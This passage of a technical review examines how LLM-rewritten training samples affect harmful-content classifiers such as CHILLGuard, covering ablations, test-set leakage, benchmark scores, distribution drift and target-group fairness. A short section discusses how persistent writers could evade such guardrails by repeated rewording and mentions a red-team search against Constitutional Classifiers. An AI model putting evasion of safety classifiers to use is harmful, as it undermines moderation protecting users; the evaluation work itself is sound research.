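| Political content | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Discrimination | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Commercial violations | 7.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Violations of personal rights | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong or useless information | 4.4 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Overall | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Scores fell for every type of harm at every classifier size, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. It is less clear that the classifiers lost an ability to infer implied meaning. Scores fell a lot on political content and discrimination, where the rewriting prompts call for irony and allusion, but the two larger classifiers lost at least as much on wrong or useless information, where the prompts mostly imitate scientific writing.

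The ablation also didn't test training without any rewrites, because CHILLGuard's training loop produces them too. Yu and colleagues say only that they removed the strategy-based samples, but their scores suggest that the loop was still running. The 8-billion-parameter classifier reached 85.30 without the strategy rewrites, while one trained on the full dataset without the loop reached 78.87. If the loop wrote four versions of each of the remaining 327,656 samples, the classifier in the ablation still trained on about 1.3 million rewrites.

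The ablation removes harmless rewrites along with the implicitly harmful ones, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributes. Yu and colleagues also didn't replace the removed samples with an equal number of other texts, so some of the drop in performance could come from having less training data.

Removing the rewrites also took away most of the training data that resembled the test set. The test set draws only on the three sources that Yu and colleagues prepared themselves: real users' prompts, prompts that a model wrote from retrieved social media posts, and strategy rewrites. The rewrites make up 64% of the training samples from those three sources. Most of the remaining training data (284,223 samples) came from two public datasets, which contribute nothing to the test set.

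### What CHILLGuard's test set contains

| Source | Test samples | Share | Harmful samples | Share of harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy rewrites | 31,961 | 62% | 14,260 | 57% |
| Model-written from retrieved posts | 18,600 | 36% | 10,540 | 42% |
| Real users' prompts | 1,184 | 2% | 254 | 1% |
| Total | 51,745 | 100% | 25,054 | 100% |

A language model wrote nearly 98% of the test samples, so the overall F1 barely reflects performance on the other 2%. If a classifier with 90% precision and recall began missing all 254 harmful prompts from real users, its overall F1 would fall by only about half a point. But an improvement of about 8 points on the strategy rewrites alone would be enough to produce the 8-billion-parameter classifier's entire 4.5-point gain.

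A separate score for the real prompts would be more useful. With 254 harmful prompts, the sample is small but large enough to show a big effect, since a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Yu and colleagues break their scores down by category of harm but not by source.

Some of the gain may also come from learning the labellers' mistakes, because the same panel of language models labelled the rewrites in both the training and test sets.

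### Rewrites of the same seed in training and test data

Yu and colleagues compared every test sample with all 405,007 training samples and found no exact copies and no near copies. They measured similarity by breaking each text into overlapping sequences of eight units (words or characters):

similarity = sequences that occur in both texts / sequences that occur in either text

A score of 0.9 or more counted as a near copy. For 70.8% of the test samples, even the most similar training sample scored below 0.1.

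This check is good at finding copied text but bad at finding two rewrites of the same seed. Take these two invented rewrites of "Your brother is an idiot":

- "Your brother locked his keys in the car again. Truly a great mind."
- "Your brother locked his keys in the car again. What a genius."

They share two of nine eight-word sequences, so they score 0.22 and pass easily. A rewrite about the Trojan horse shares none with either of them and scores 0.

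Yu and colleagues say that no sample appears in both the training and test sets, but they don't say whether they split the seeds before rewriting or the rewrites afterwards. Splitting the rewrites would often put rewrites of the same seed in both sets. The dataset has an average of 2.3 rewrites per collected prompt, and 71% of all rewrites are in the training set. If the rewrites were split at random, a test rewrite with one sibling (another rewrite of the same seed) would have a 71% chance of that sibling being in the training set. With two siblings, the chance of at least one being there would be 91%.

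A sibling in the training set shares the test rewrite's topic, target and usually its label, so the classifier could recognise the rewrite by its content without having learned anything general about irony. The ablation would also exaggerate the benefit of rewriting, because removing the rewrites from the training set would also remove the test samples' siblings. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning each seed to one set before they rewrite it.

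Training a classifier on text from one source nearly always helps it classify more text from that source, so training on CHILLGuard's rewrites very likely improves detection of similar rewrites. The size of the improvement is uncertain.

### CHILLGuard on outside benchmarks

Yu and colleagues also tested CHILLGuard on datasets from other teams, translating the English ones into Chinese. Annotators checked 500 of the translations and judged that 1.6% distorted the meaning. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter CHILLGuard with whichever other guardrail scored highest, regardless of size.

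| Benchmark | Text | CHILLGuard F1 | Best other guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseSafe | prompts | 77.4 | 68.1 (PolyGuard) |
| SafetyPrompts | prompts | 73.4 | 63.8 (PolyGuard) |
| Do-Not-Answer | prompts | 56.5 | 28.3 (Qwen3Guard, 4 billion) |
| PolyGuardPrompts | prompts | 84.8 | 86.3 (PolyGuard) |
| WildGuardTest | prompts | 80.3 | 83.5 (PolyGuard) |
| BeaverTails | answers | 79.7 | 85.1 (Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion) |
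| PolyGuardPrompts | answers | 69.5 | 74.9 (LlamaGuard 3) |
| RTP-LX | answers | 88.3 | 96.4 (LlamaGuard 3) |

By these scores, another guardrail beats CHILLGuard on five of the eight tests, although Yu and colleagues write that CHILLGuard consistently outperforms the others. CHILLGuard has the largest leads, and it wins on both prompt benchmarks that were originally in Chinese. It does worse on answers, which is unsurprising as far as the rewriting goes, because the rewritten samples are user prompts.

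Two of the benchmarks, PolyGuardPrompts and WildGuardTest, are closely related to CHILLGuard's training data. PolyGuard's Chinese data supplies 53% of CHILLGuard's training samples, and according to *PolyGuard* (2025), 1.47 million of the 1.91 million samples in the full multilingual collection are machine translations of WildGuard's training data. Because the two benchmarks come from these same projects, they are a fairly easy test of how well CHILLGuard classifies unfamiliar text. PolyGuard outperforms CHILLGuard on both.

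This doesn't necessarily mean that CHILLGuard saw the test samples during training. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that none of the 29,325 prompt-and-answer pairs in PolyGuardPrompts appears in PolyGuard's training collection. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and 29,325 is exactly 17 times 1,725, the size of WildGuardTest. The two benchmarks therefore probably contain the same prompts in different translations, so leading or trailing on both is little more evidence than leading or trailing on one.

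The other public dataset in the training set, from OpenGuardrails, supplies 70,908 samples, including 30% of the harmful ones. Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails* describes a dataset from that team as a merger of translated and aligned versions of several Chinese safety datasets. If one of the benchmarks contributed to that dataset, it is not a fully independent test. The duplicate check that Yu and colleagues describe covers only their own test set.

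Yu and colleagues also trained five other guardrails on CHILLGuard's training set and tested them on ChineseSafe and SafetyPrompts. All five improved on both, by between 4 and 24 points, though they stayed at least 7 points behind CHILLGuard. The dataset is therefore useful for more than one model. But 81% of it is material other than the rewrites, and Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the rewriting ablation on any outside benchmark, so it is unclear how much the rewrites contributed to these gains.

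Some of the gain probably comes from learning a Chinese content policy. Guardrails built for other policies pass text that CHILLGuard's policy forbids. The clearest example is wrong or useless information, on which the largest ShieldGemma model has an F1 of 2. Training on any labelled examples of that category, implicit or blunt, would help. None of the outside results includes a separate score for implicit harm, and translated English benchmarks probably contain few Chinese homophones or allusions.

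### Earlier results with paraphrased posts

In their two 2024 studies, Casula and colleagues isolated the effect of rewriting better by training the same classifier on original posts and on rewrites of those posts. Their prompts asked for plain or informal paraphrases, so the results show the effect of changing the wording but not of deliberately hiding the harm.

Casula and colleagues ran the larger study, in which almost half of the relabelled paraphrases had changed class. They trained a RoBERTa Large classifier on 30,132 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, on paraphrases of those posts, or on both. They tested it on 3,524 held-out posts from the same dataset, on 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US elections, and on HateCheck's 3,727 test sentences. The macro-F1 scores are averages over five runs.

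| Training data | Same dataset | Tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 paraphrases | 0.769 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| Mistral paraphrases | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral paraphrases, filtered | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |
| Original posts and Mixtral paraphrases | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |

Training on paraphrases alone raised the HateCheck score from 0.386 to as much as 0.665 but lowered the score on the original dataset by about 0.04 to 0.06. Training on both paraphrases and the original posts kept most of the HateCheck gain and avoided the drop on the original dataset. Two smaller classifiers gave similar results. Paraphrases raised the HateCheck score of one of them, DeBERTa, from 0.347 to between 0.597 and 0.638, but lowered its score on the original dataset by 0.07 to 0.10.

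Filtering the paraphrases with a classifier removed the benefit on HateCheck, but the score on the original dataset stayed close to that of a classifier trained on the original posts. A likely reason is that the few hundred hateful samples left after filtering were blunt and were enough for the classifier to learn the same vocabulary as before.

The smaller study, *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, used only filtered rewrites from Llama 2, and its results on unfamiliar data are mixed. Casula and colleagues trained each classifier on about 2,000 to 3,000 posts from one of the two datasets, then tested it on both datasets and on HateCheck.

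| Training posts | Tested on | Originals | Paraphrases | Informal rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Tweets | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.606 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | HateCheck | 0.338 | 0.351 | 0.359 |
| Tweets | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.684 |
| Tweets | HateCheck | 0.519 | 0.508 | 0.470 |

Training on rewrites of one dataset of real posts, instead of the originals, improved detection on the other dataset. On HateCheck, it helped slightly with one set of seeds and hurt with the other. Classifiers trained on the originals could make up to ten passes through the data, while those trained on rewrites stopped after three. Shorter training can reduce overfitting, which might explain some of the improvement on unfamiliar posts.

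### Whether the classifiers simply flag more text

About 70% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so a classifier that flags very little can raise its score there by flagging more of everything. The effect is large even for a classifier that flags sentences at random:

| Share of sentences flagged at random | Macro-F1 if 70% are hateful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.50 |

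By this measure, the classifier trained on the original posts (0.386) does slightly worse than flagging a quarter of the sentences at random. Flagging more sentences at random could raise the random score to 0.50 but no higher. The classifier trained on unfiltered paraphrases scores 0.665, well above that limit, so it must be separating hateful sentences from harmless ones to some extent.

A less extreme version of the same explanation is still possible. The original classifier may already rank many hateful sentences above harmless ones but flag too few of them. Lowering its threshold might then have produced much of the gain without new training data. Macro-F1 alone can't show whether this is the case, because a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15% scores 0.67 on such a test, and so does one with a recall of 79% and a false alarm rate of 45%.

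The larger study gives separate scores for hateful and harmless text on the held-out posts from the original dataset, but not on HateCheck. About 26% of the held-out posts are hateful, and readers can estimate the error rates from these figures.

| Training data | Recall | False alarm rate | Share of posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 71% | 9% | 25% |
| Unfiltered paraphrases | 81–86% | 20–24% | 36–40% |
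| Original posts and unfiltered paraphrases | 74–75% | 11% | 27–28% |

The classifiers trained on paraphrases alone flag much more text, and their false alarm rate is at least double. Label drift in the paraphrases would produce this pattern. The extra false alarms matter little on HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, but they would be a serious problem on a platform where few posts are.

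The results are more encouraging for the classifiers trained on both kinds of data. They flag only slightly more of the held-out posts than the original classifier does, yet they score between 0.558 and 0.619 on HateCheck. This suggests that they learned something useful from the paraphrases, perhaps to rely less on slurs. However, they could still be flagging many more HateCheck sentences than the original classifier does. A fair comparison would set each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless sentences, then compare how many hateful ones they catch.

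In the smaller study, the scores for each class suggest that the HateCheck gain came from the classifier flagging slightly more sentences, both hateful and harmless. With informal rewrites of the Measuring Hate Speech posts, F1 on the hateful sentences rose from 0.206 to 0.255, while F1 on the harmless ones slipped from 0.470 to 0.463. If 70% of the sentences are hateful, these scores imply that recall rose from about 12% to 15% and the false alarm rate rose by about 4 percentage points.

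The improvement on the tweets looks sounder. With paraphrases of the same posts, F1 rose from 0.260 to 0.423 on abusive tweets and from 0.820 to 0.835 on the others. Even there, the tweets are labeled for offensive content, which is broader than hate speech. A classifier trained to find hate speech will flag too few offensive tweets, so any change that makes it flag more is likely to improve its scores.

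### Other tests on human-written text

*LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz, 2024) trained separate GPT-3 generators on the toxic and non-toxic posts of six datasets. Each generator then wrote about 40,000 new texts rather than rewriting existing posts. A classifier filter discarded up to 96% of the toxic ones. Adding the remaining texts to the training data did not improve hate speech detection, but it modestly improved the detection of patronising and condescending language.

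That contrast is interesting because condescension is usually implicit. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suggest that GPT-3's safety measures limited its hateful output more than its patronising output. They tested on held-out posts from the dataset that trained the generator, the same kind of test in which Casula and colleagues found no gain. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out an improvement on posts from other sources.

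In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that, on Chinese text, a classifier trained on their generated toxic samples averaged 91.97% accuracy across five public test sets, while one trained on a mixture of those datasets' own training data averaged 90.83%.

The studies make it plausible that training on generated samples helps classifiers with unfamiliar human-written text, as the earlier results from *ToxiGen* also suggested. They provide much less evidence about implicit harm. Neither study by Casula and colleagues reports a separate score for the HateCheck sentences that express hatred without slurs or swearing. Comparing that score with the false alarm rate on the harmless look-alikes would show whether the classifier had learned to recognise implied hostility or only to flag more text.

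### Detection when people adapt

A fixed benchmark doesn't measure how people adapt to moderation. Someone who learns that a platform blocks a phrase can disguise it or switch to an allusion. Yu and colleagues list robustness to new, adaptive attack methods among CHILLGuard's limitations and don't report testing it against people who try to evade it.

Repeated attempts alone make the problem harder. If a classifier misses a share m of a writer's rewordings and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

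1 − (1 − m)^k

If a classifier misses 10% of harmful posts, a writer has a 41% chance of getting at least one past it in five attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. Halving the miss rate to 5% lowers these chances to 23% and 64%, so a large improvement on a benchmark can mean a much smaller one against a persistent writer. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't in practice. A writer learns from each blocked post, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed, but a classifier that can detect the underlying insult may catch every version.

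CHILLGuard's training loop partly imitates adaptation, since the rewriter learns from the classifier's mistakes. But the final classifier trains on that rewriter's output, and the published tests don't include a new rewriter trained against that classifier. New attackers repeatedly succeeded in *FORK*, which suggests that such a rewriter would find weaknesses. An automatic rewriter is also an imperfect substitute for a person, who usually wants readers to understand the insult and so can't disguise the wording too heavily.

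Developers could run several simpler tests before they recruit anyone. They could train the classifier without the ironic rewrites and then test it on them, to see whether training on allusion and nesting carries over to a strategy it hasn't seen. They could also test on rewrites from a different model, to see whether the classifier has learned patterns specific to one rewriter. To check how it handles codes that appear after training, they could use a dataset covering several years, such as *ParsHate*, and train on older posts and test on newer ones. Yu and colleagues report none of these comparisons for CHILLGuard.

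Yu and colleagues plan to release the model and the data, which would let other researchers check the work and build on it. The release would also let a writer test as many wordings as they like in private, without a platform noticing the failed attempts. A test that allows only a few tries, or that hides the classifier's scores, would underestimate the risk that a writer finds a wording the classifier misses.

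The closest thing to a realistic test is the 1,700-hour search for weaknesses in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Paraphrases were only part of the training data, so the result doesn't show what rewriting contributed. To measure that, testers would need to attack two otherwise identical classifiers, one trained with the rewrites and one with the same amount of other data, without knowing which was which.

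## How rewritten samples differ from real harmful text

A classifier that scores well on rewritten samples may still detect harmful text poorly on a real forum if the two kinds of text differ. Distribution drift is the difference between the mix of generated samples and the mix of harmful text that people write. It can occur without label drift, because correctly labelled insults may not be representative of the insults people write.

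### What can drift

Rewritten samples can differ from real harmful text even when their labels are correct. For example, rewritten insults may be longer and more polite than real ones but still be insults. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The share of each class can also differ. Harmful text may make up half of a training set but 1% of a forum, even if both contain the same kinds of harmful text. This is called label shift, which doesn't mean that the labels are wrong. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) distinguishes label shift, where the mix of texts within each class stays the same, from covariate shift, where the probability of each label for a given text stays the same.

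Finally, the same text can mean different things in different places, which is an example of concept shift. If the members of one forum start calling slow-witted people "Tuesdays", then "Your brother's a bit of a Tuesday" is an insult there and nonsense elsewhere. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats a text's label as probabilistic, which suits implicit harm. For example, 30% of readers might have taken a remark as an insult last year, and 70% might now.

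Rewriting can make samples differ from real harmful text in three ways at once. It changes the wording, it makes some harmful texts harmless, and if those texts keep their original labels, the training data will include texts labeled harmful that readers would judge harmless.

### How much extra error drift allows

Total variation distance measures how far apart two mixes are. It is the largest difference between the shares that the two mixes give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In this invented example, all the texts are insults:

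| Kind of insult | Share of real insults | Share of generated insults |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 40% | 5% |
| Ironic | 30% | 60% |
| Allusive | 20% | 35% |
| New slang | 10% | 0% |

The distance is half the sum of the differences, (35 + 30 + 15 + 10)/2 = 45 points, or 0.45. It limits how much worse a classifier can do on real text:

error on real text ≤ error on generated text + total variation distance

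A classifier's error rates on the two mixes can differ by at most the total variation distance between the mixes. Each error rate is the share of a mix that the classifier gets wrong, and no set of texts can have shares in the two mixes that differ by more than that distance.

A classifier that misses all blunt insults and all new slang reaches the limit exactly, with an error of 5% on the generated insults and 50% on the real ones. One that misses only the ironic insults has an error of 60% on the generated insults and 30% on the real ones, and one that misses a tenth of every kind has an error of 10% on both. The distance between the generated and real insults is the same in all three cases.

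The bound holds in this simple form if the distance covers texts together with their correct labels, but it needs another term if the distance covers the texts alone. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates an older version with three parts: the error on the training source, the distance between the two sets of texts, and the difference in how the two sets are labelled. The last part matters when labels are inherited. If two collections contained the same texts but a fifth of the training labels were wrong, the distance between the texts would be 0, yet a classifier that reproduced its training labels would still be wrong a fifth of the time.

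Generating more samples doesn't reduce the drift between rewritten samples and real harmful text. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound for a trained classifier that includes a separate term for learning from a limited number of samples. That term shrinks as the training set grows, but the terms for drift in the texts and in their labels stay the same size.

### Estimating the distance

Nobody can calculate the total variation distance between two kinds of text directly, because there are far too many possible texts. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, estimate it with a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real samples from generated ones. On a sample with equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator has an error of (1 − distance)/2. An actual discriminator can't do better than that, so its error gives a minimum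 for the distance:

total variation distance ≥ 1 − 2 × error

A discriminator that is right 88% of the time has an error of 0.12, so the distance is at least 0.76. If the harm classifier's error on generated text were 5%, the bound would allow an error of 81% or more on real text. But a discriminator that does no better than guessing doesn't prove that the two kinds of text are alike, because it may be a poor discriminator.

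People can also serve as the discriminator. Casula and colleagues gave annotators 500 posts from their paraphrasing study, without saying how many were model-written, and the annotators were right 88% of the time. However, 75% of the posts were model-written, so answering "model" every time would have scored 75%. For an unbalanced sample like this, the minimum distance is the share of model-written posts that the annotators recognised minus the share of human posts they mistook for model-written.

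An accuracy of 88% on this sample implies a distance of at least 0.52. The separate results for each model raise that minimum. The annotators recognised 87% of the posts by Llama 2, 90% of those by Mistral and 92% of those by Mixtral, which implies that they were right about roughly 83% of the human posts and that the distance is at least 0.73. The published precision of 0.83 doesn't fit these figures. If that precision and the published recall of 0.90 were both correct, the annotators would have misjudged over half of the human posts, and the minimum distance would fall to about 0.35.

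The annotators were also experts in model-written text, and some of the posts were probably refusals or descriptions of the original, which are easy to spot. Even so, this is decent evidence that the paraphrases differed substantially from the posts they replaced.

### Why a large distance doesn't prove failure

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that if some real data lies outside what the generator produces, a sufficiently flexible classifier can, in the worst case, be nearly perfect on generated data and nearly always wrong on the real data the generator doesn't cover. No test on generated data would reveal the problem, even with unlimited samples.

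They then built such a classifier for images. They took 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears, had a model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four image generators, which produced 32,200 counterparts. A network could distinguish the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly. They trained a classifier on correctly labeled generated images and mislabeled real ones. It misclassified about 0.5% of the generated images and 99.25% of the real ones.

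When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different networks on generated images alone, the networks that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones. For one generator, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real images. The researchers attribute this to the networks' built-in tendency to treat similar inputs alike, though they say it is still unclear why ordinary training works so much better than the worst case.

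Both the size and the direction of the drift matter. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, the researchers gradually moved the generated data away from the real data. When this shift removed one class from the training data, the error rose almost immediately to chance level. When both classes remained, the typical classifier still did much better than chance even after the generated and real data no longer overlapped, although results varied widely between runs.

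These experiments used images and points, but the same distinction probably applies to text. A rewriter that makes harmful and harmless texts equally formal causes the milder kind of drift. It is much more serious if the rewriter removes every insult about a group, because the classifier then has no harmful examples about that group.

### Polite wording and missing groups

The paraphrases in the study by Casula and colleagues were often recognizable by their convoluted phrasing and oddly polite word choice, as in this invented example: "I must respectfully question your brother's intellectual capacity." Annotators judged the grammar incorrect in only 1 to 2% of the paraphrases and found mistakes about the world in 4 to 5%.

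The researchers also listed the ten words most typical of hateful posts targeting each of seven characteristics, which were age, disability, gender, origin, race, religion and sexuality. Swear words and slurs dominated most of the lists for the original posts. The lists for Mixtral's paraphrases contained no slurs, and every one included "individual" or "individuals". Other new entries were plain terms for people, such as "woman" and "homosexual".

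A classifier could learn to use words like these as shortcuts for detecting harm. "Individual" is rare in casual posts, so relying on it would mainly cause the classifier to miss harm. "Woman" is common in harmless posts, and the classifier would wrongly flag many of them if it treated the word as a sign of hatred.

Over a third of Mixtral's paraphrases also no longer referred to the group or groups that the original post mentioned. Of the posts that mentioned several kinds of group, over half mentioned only one kind or none after paraphrasing. For example, "Old men like your brother can't park" refers to age and gender, but a paraphrase such as "Some people find parking difficult" refers to neither.

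References to gender, race and sexuality fell heavily, while references to religion and disability fell less. Casula and colleagues suggest that developers train models hardest not to produce hate against its most common targets, so the models avoid mentioning those groups most. If that is right, rewriting could unbalance a dataset whose builders had carefully balanced its targets.

Similar differences appear in cyberbullying conversations written by language models, which *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared with real ones. The models reproduced the broad structure, including the roles of bully and victim and the overall amounts of toxicity and profanity. They were worse at reproducing humour, attempts to repair the relationship and the mix of specific types of bullying, so comparing profanity counts alone would overstate the similarity.

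*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports that adjusting models to write more like social media users reduced differences from human text in features such as sentence length, but not in emotional tone. Settings that kept the meaning closer to the human replies used for comparison also made the text easier to detect as AI-written. A rewriting prompt has to preserve the seed's meaning to keep its label, so limiting label drift may make style drift harder to reduce.

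### The stock of insults

Even a model that readily generates insults may use fewer kinds than people do. Pletenev and colleagues trained detoxification models, which turn toxic text into neutral text, on the output of their unrestricted versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and of Cogito. Each detoxification model received a joint score for removing toxicity, preserving meaning and writing fluently.

| Training data | Joint score | Distinct insults in the data |
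|---|---|---|
| Toxic text written by people | 0.481 | 390 |
| Toxic text generated from neutral sentences | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 |
| Toxic text generated from negative film reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 |

Models trained on each of the ten generated datasets performed worse than models trained on the human data. The researchers report a drop of up to 30%, though the scores in the table give 33%, and attribute it to the small, repetitive set of insults in the generated data.

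The paper's figures fit poorly with a lack of variety as the explanation. The film-review datasets produced by far the worst models, yet they averaged more distinct insults than the other generated datasets (360 against 326). Most of the extra loss was in the score for preserving meaning, which fell from 0.634 with human data to between 0.472 and 0.559. Film reviews also differ in topic from the test sentences, which came from the same collection as the neutral sentences. Drift in topic and meaning therefore seems a more likely cause of the largest drops. A lack of variety could still explain some of the 5 to 11% loss with the other datasets, although the best of those models was trained on data with only 310 distinct insults.

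Counting distinct insults also ignores how often each one occurs. In the data from the larger Qwen model, the most common swear word made up 56% of all uses of the top five. The figure was 42% in the human data and 41% in the data from the smaller Llama model. Qwen was clearly repetitive, but by this measure Llama was no more repetitive than people.

This may seem to contradict an earlier result. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula and colleagues found in 2024 that rewriting raised the overall variety of words. But overall variety counts every word, and most words in an insulting post aren't insults. Take these invented examples:

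| Original posts | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| "Your brother is an idiot" | "Your brother is an idiot who can't read a map" |
| "Your brother is a muppet" | "What an idiot your brother was at dinner" |
| "Your brother is a numpty" | "Only an idiot like your brother would buy that boat" |

The number of distinct words rises from 8 to 20, while the number of distinct insults falls from 3 to 1. Both results can therefore be right, especially since Casula and colleagues had a safety-trained model reword real posts, while Pletenev and colleagues had unrestricted models add abuse to other text.

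Neither count is enough for implicit harm. A thousand ironic rewrites could have no swear words and a wide vocabulary, yet all rely on mock praise. Developers would have to count the different ways the texts convey the insult, which takes human judgement or a model that detects irony reliably.

### Why rewriters write differently from people

Safety training is the most obvious cause of the polite wording and the missing targets, but a model's general tendencies must also contribute. Casula and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral and Mixtral, which officially had no moderation mechanisms, and the Qwen model was repetitive with its refusals disabled.

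These patterns matter because one model may generate the whole dataset. A single model repeats the same few phrases, whereas a forum's posts come from thousands of people who each have their own favourite insults. Pletenev and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, but one swear word still dominated Qwen's output.

Using several models reduces dependence on any one, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues used eight for *PersonaHate*. However, it doesn't guarantee an even mix. Their published rates imply that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 wrote about 43% of the hateful text. The three commercial models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) wrote about 5% of it but 23% of the rest. A classifier could therefore learn to treat the commercial models' style as a sign that a text is harmless.

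Rewriters also tend to produce obvious irony. The insult about the locked car contains both the mistake and the mock praise, because a rewrite has to make sense on its own. On a forum, where readers may already know about the mistake, the whole reply may be "genius". Label checks probably strengthen this tendency, since the judges are more likely to accept irony when the text includes the context needed to recognize it.

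Rewritten samples also miss new slang. A model can't use a code that people invented after its training ended, unless the code appears in the seed or the prompt. If none of these use "Tuesday" as an insult, the rewriter won't either, however many samples the developer requests. Such terms make up the uncovered region in the proof by Odunlami and colleagues. That region grows as people invent new terms, so the drift increases over time even if the classifier and its training data stay the same.

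### Effects on different target groups

A classifier may protect some groups less well if generated text underrepresents them. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, tested whether generated posts could instead make detection more even across groups. They started with 1,000 labelled posts and added up to 30,000 new ones, using several models and prompts. Some prompts named a group, and for these they divided the new posts equally among the seven kinds of target.

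For comparison, they made 30,000 simple edits of the original posts by swapping words for synonyms or randomly inserting, moving or deleting words. They also tried repeating the original posts. The table shows the F1 score for hateful posts about each kind of target. The last column is for Llama 3.1 with three example posts and a named group in each prompt. This setup had the highest overall macro-F1 of any generated data.

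| Target | 1,000 posts | Posts repeated | Simple edits | Llama 3.1 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.678 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.620 |

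Generated posts improved detection for every kind of target and narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 27 points to 22. The simple edits narrowed it by the same amount with a small fraction of the computation, and they scored higher than every set of generated posts for all targets except age. Most of the differences between the last two columns are too small to mean much. The edits had a much larger lead on HateCheck, where their F1 on hateful sentences about trans people was 0.485, compared with 0.240 for the best generated data.

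Casula and Tonelli suggest that small edits to existing posts make a classifier more robust, while generated posts are more likely to add noise. The edits also keep most of each post's words, including its insults and the group it names. When generating posts, the models often got the group wrong. Annotators checked 70 posts from each combination of model and prompt. Among the posts that made sense and whose prompt named a group, the right group appeared in only 36 to 72%. The posts were therefore spread unevenly across groups, even though the prompts were divided equally.

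Realistic posts weren't necessarily more useful. *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, Casula's 2024 doctoral thesis, describes an earlier version of the experiment. Annotators judged none of the posts they checked from one T5 model realistic, yet adding that model's posts raised macro-F1 from 0.773 to 0.798, among the best results for generated text. Another model's posts were equally nonsensical and brought almost no gain. Casula suggests that even realistic posts may differ too much from the test data to help. The T5 model's gain also suggests that some of the benefit of added data has little to do with how closely it resembles real posts.

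### How drift can accompany better scores

Rewriting can make training data less like one dataset and more like another. The original posts in the paraphrasing study often attack people with slurs. HateCheck's sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", and Casula and Tonelli note that these use more neutral group names. Paraphrasing replaced slurs with neutral names, so it probably made the vocabulary more like HateCheck's and less like that of the original posts. This would help explain why classifiers trained only on paraphrases improved on HateCheck but did slightly worse on held-out posts from the original dataset.

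The same classifiers also improved on tweets written by real people, so a resemblance to HateCheck's templates can't fully explain the improvement. Casula and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn different shortcuts from the original posts and the paraphrases. Paraphrasing removes most of the slurs a classifier would otherwise rely on, so it has to use other features. Some of these may be real signs of hostility, while others may be new shortcuts, such as the word "individual", which causes few errors on tweets because people rarely use it there.

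A shortcut based on "woman" or "homosexual" would do more damage, but an overall score could hide it if the classifier caught enough additional hate elsewhere. Casula and colleagues raise this risk but leave it for future work.

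## Keeping generated samples close to real harm

Developers can reduce distribution drift by giving the generator real text to imitate, or they can accept some drift and correct for it when they train the classifier. Both approaches need real text, and so does any test of whether they worked.

### Retrieving current posts

Developers can supply slang that a rewriter has never seen by retrieving posts that contain the slang and putting them in the prompt. A few posts that use "Tuesday" as an insult would give the model the word and its meaning.

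Yu and colleagues used retrieval for a separate part of CHILLGuard's data. They chose 20 keywords for each of the 31 categories of harm and had Gemini 3.1 Pro expand each list to about 80. They then searched Quora, X and Weibo in Chinese and English, which produced about 480,000 posts. An embedding model turned each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. To build a prompt, a program combined a category's name with a few of its keywords, found the 100 closest posts and picked five at random. The larger Dolphin model then turned the five posts into requests that someone might send to a chatbot, with instructions to change as little as possible and add no new information.

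The 59,520 samples made this way should stay close to real posts in topic and vocabulary. However, the keyword search probably missed contempt expressed without the keywords. The team also machine-translated any English text into Chinese, which can lose slang. Yu and colleagues never trained a classifier without the retrieved samples, so it is unclear how much those samples improve detection.

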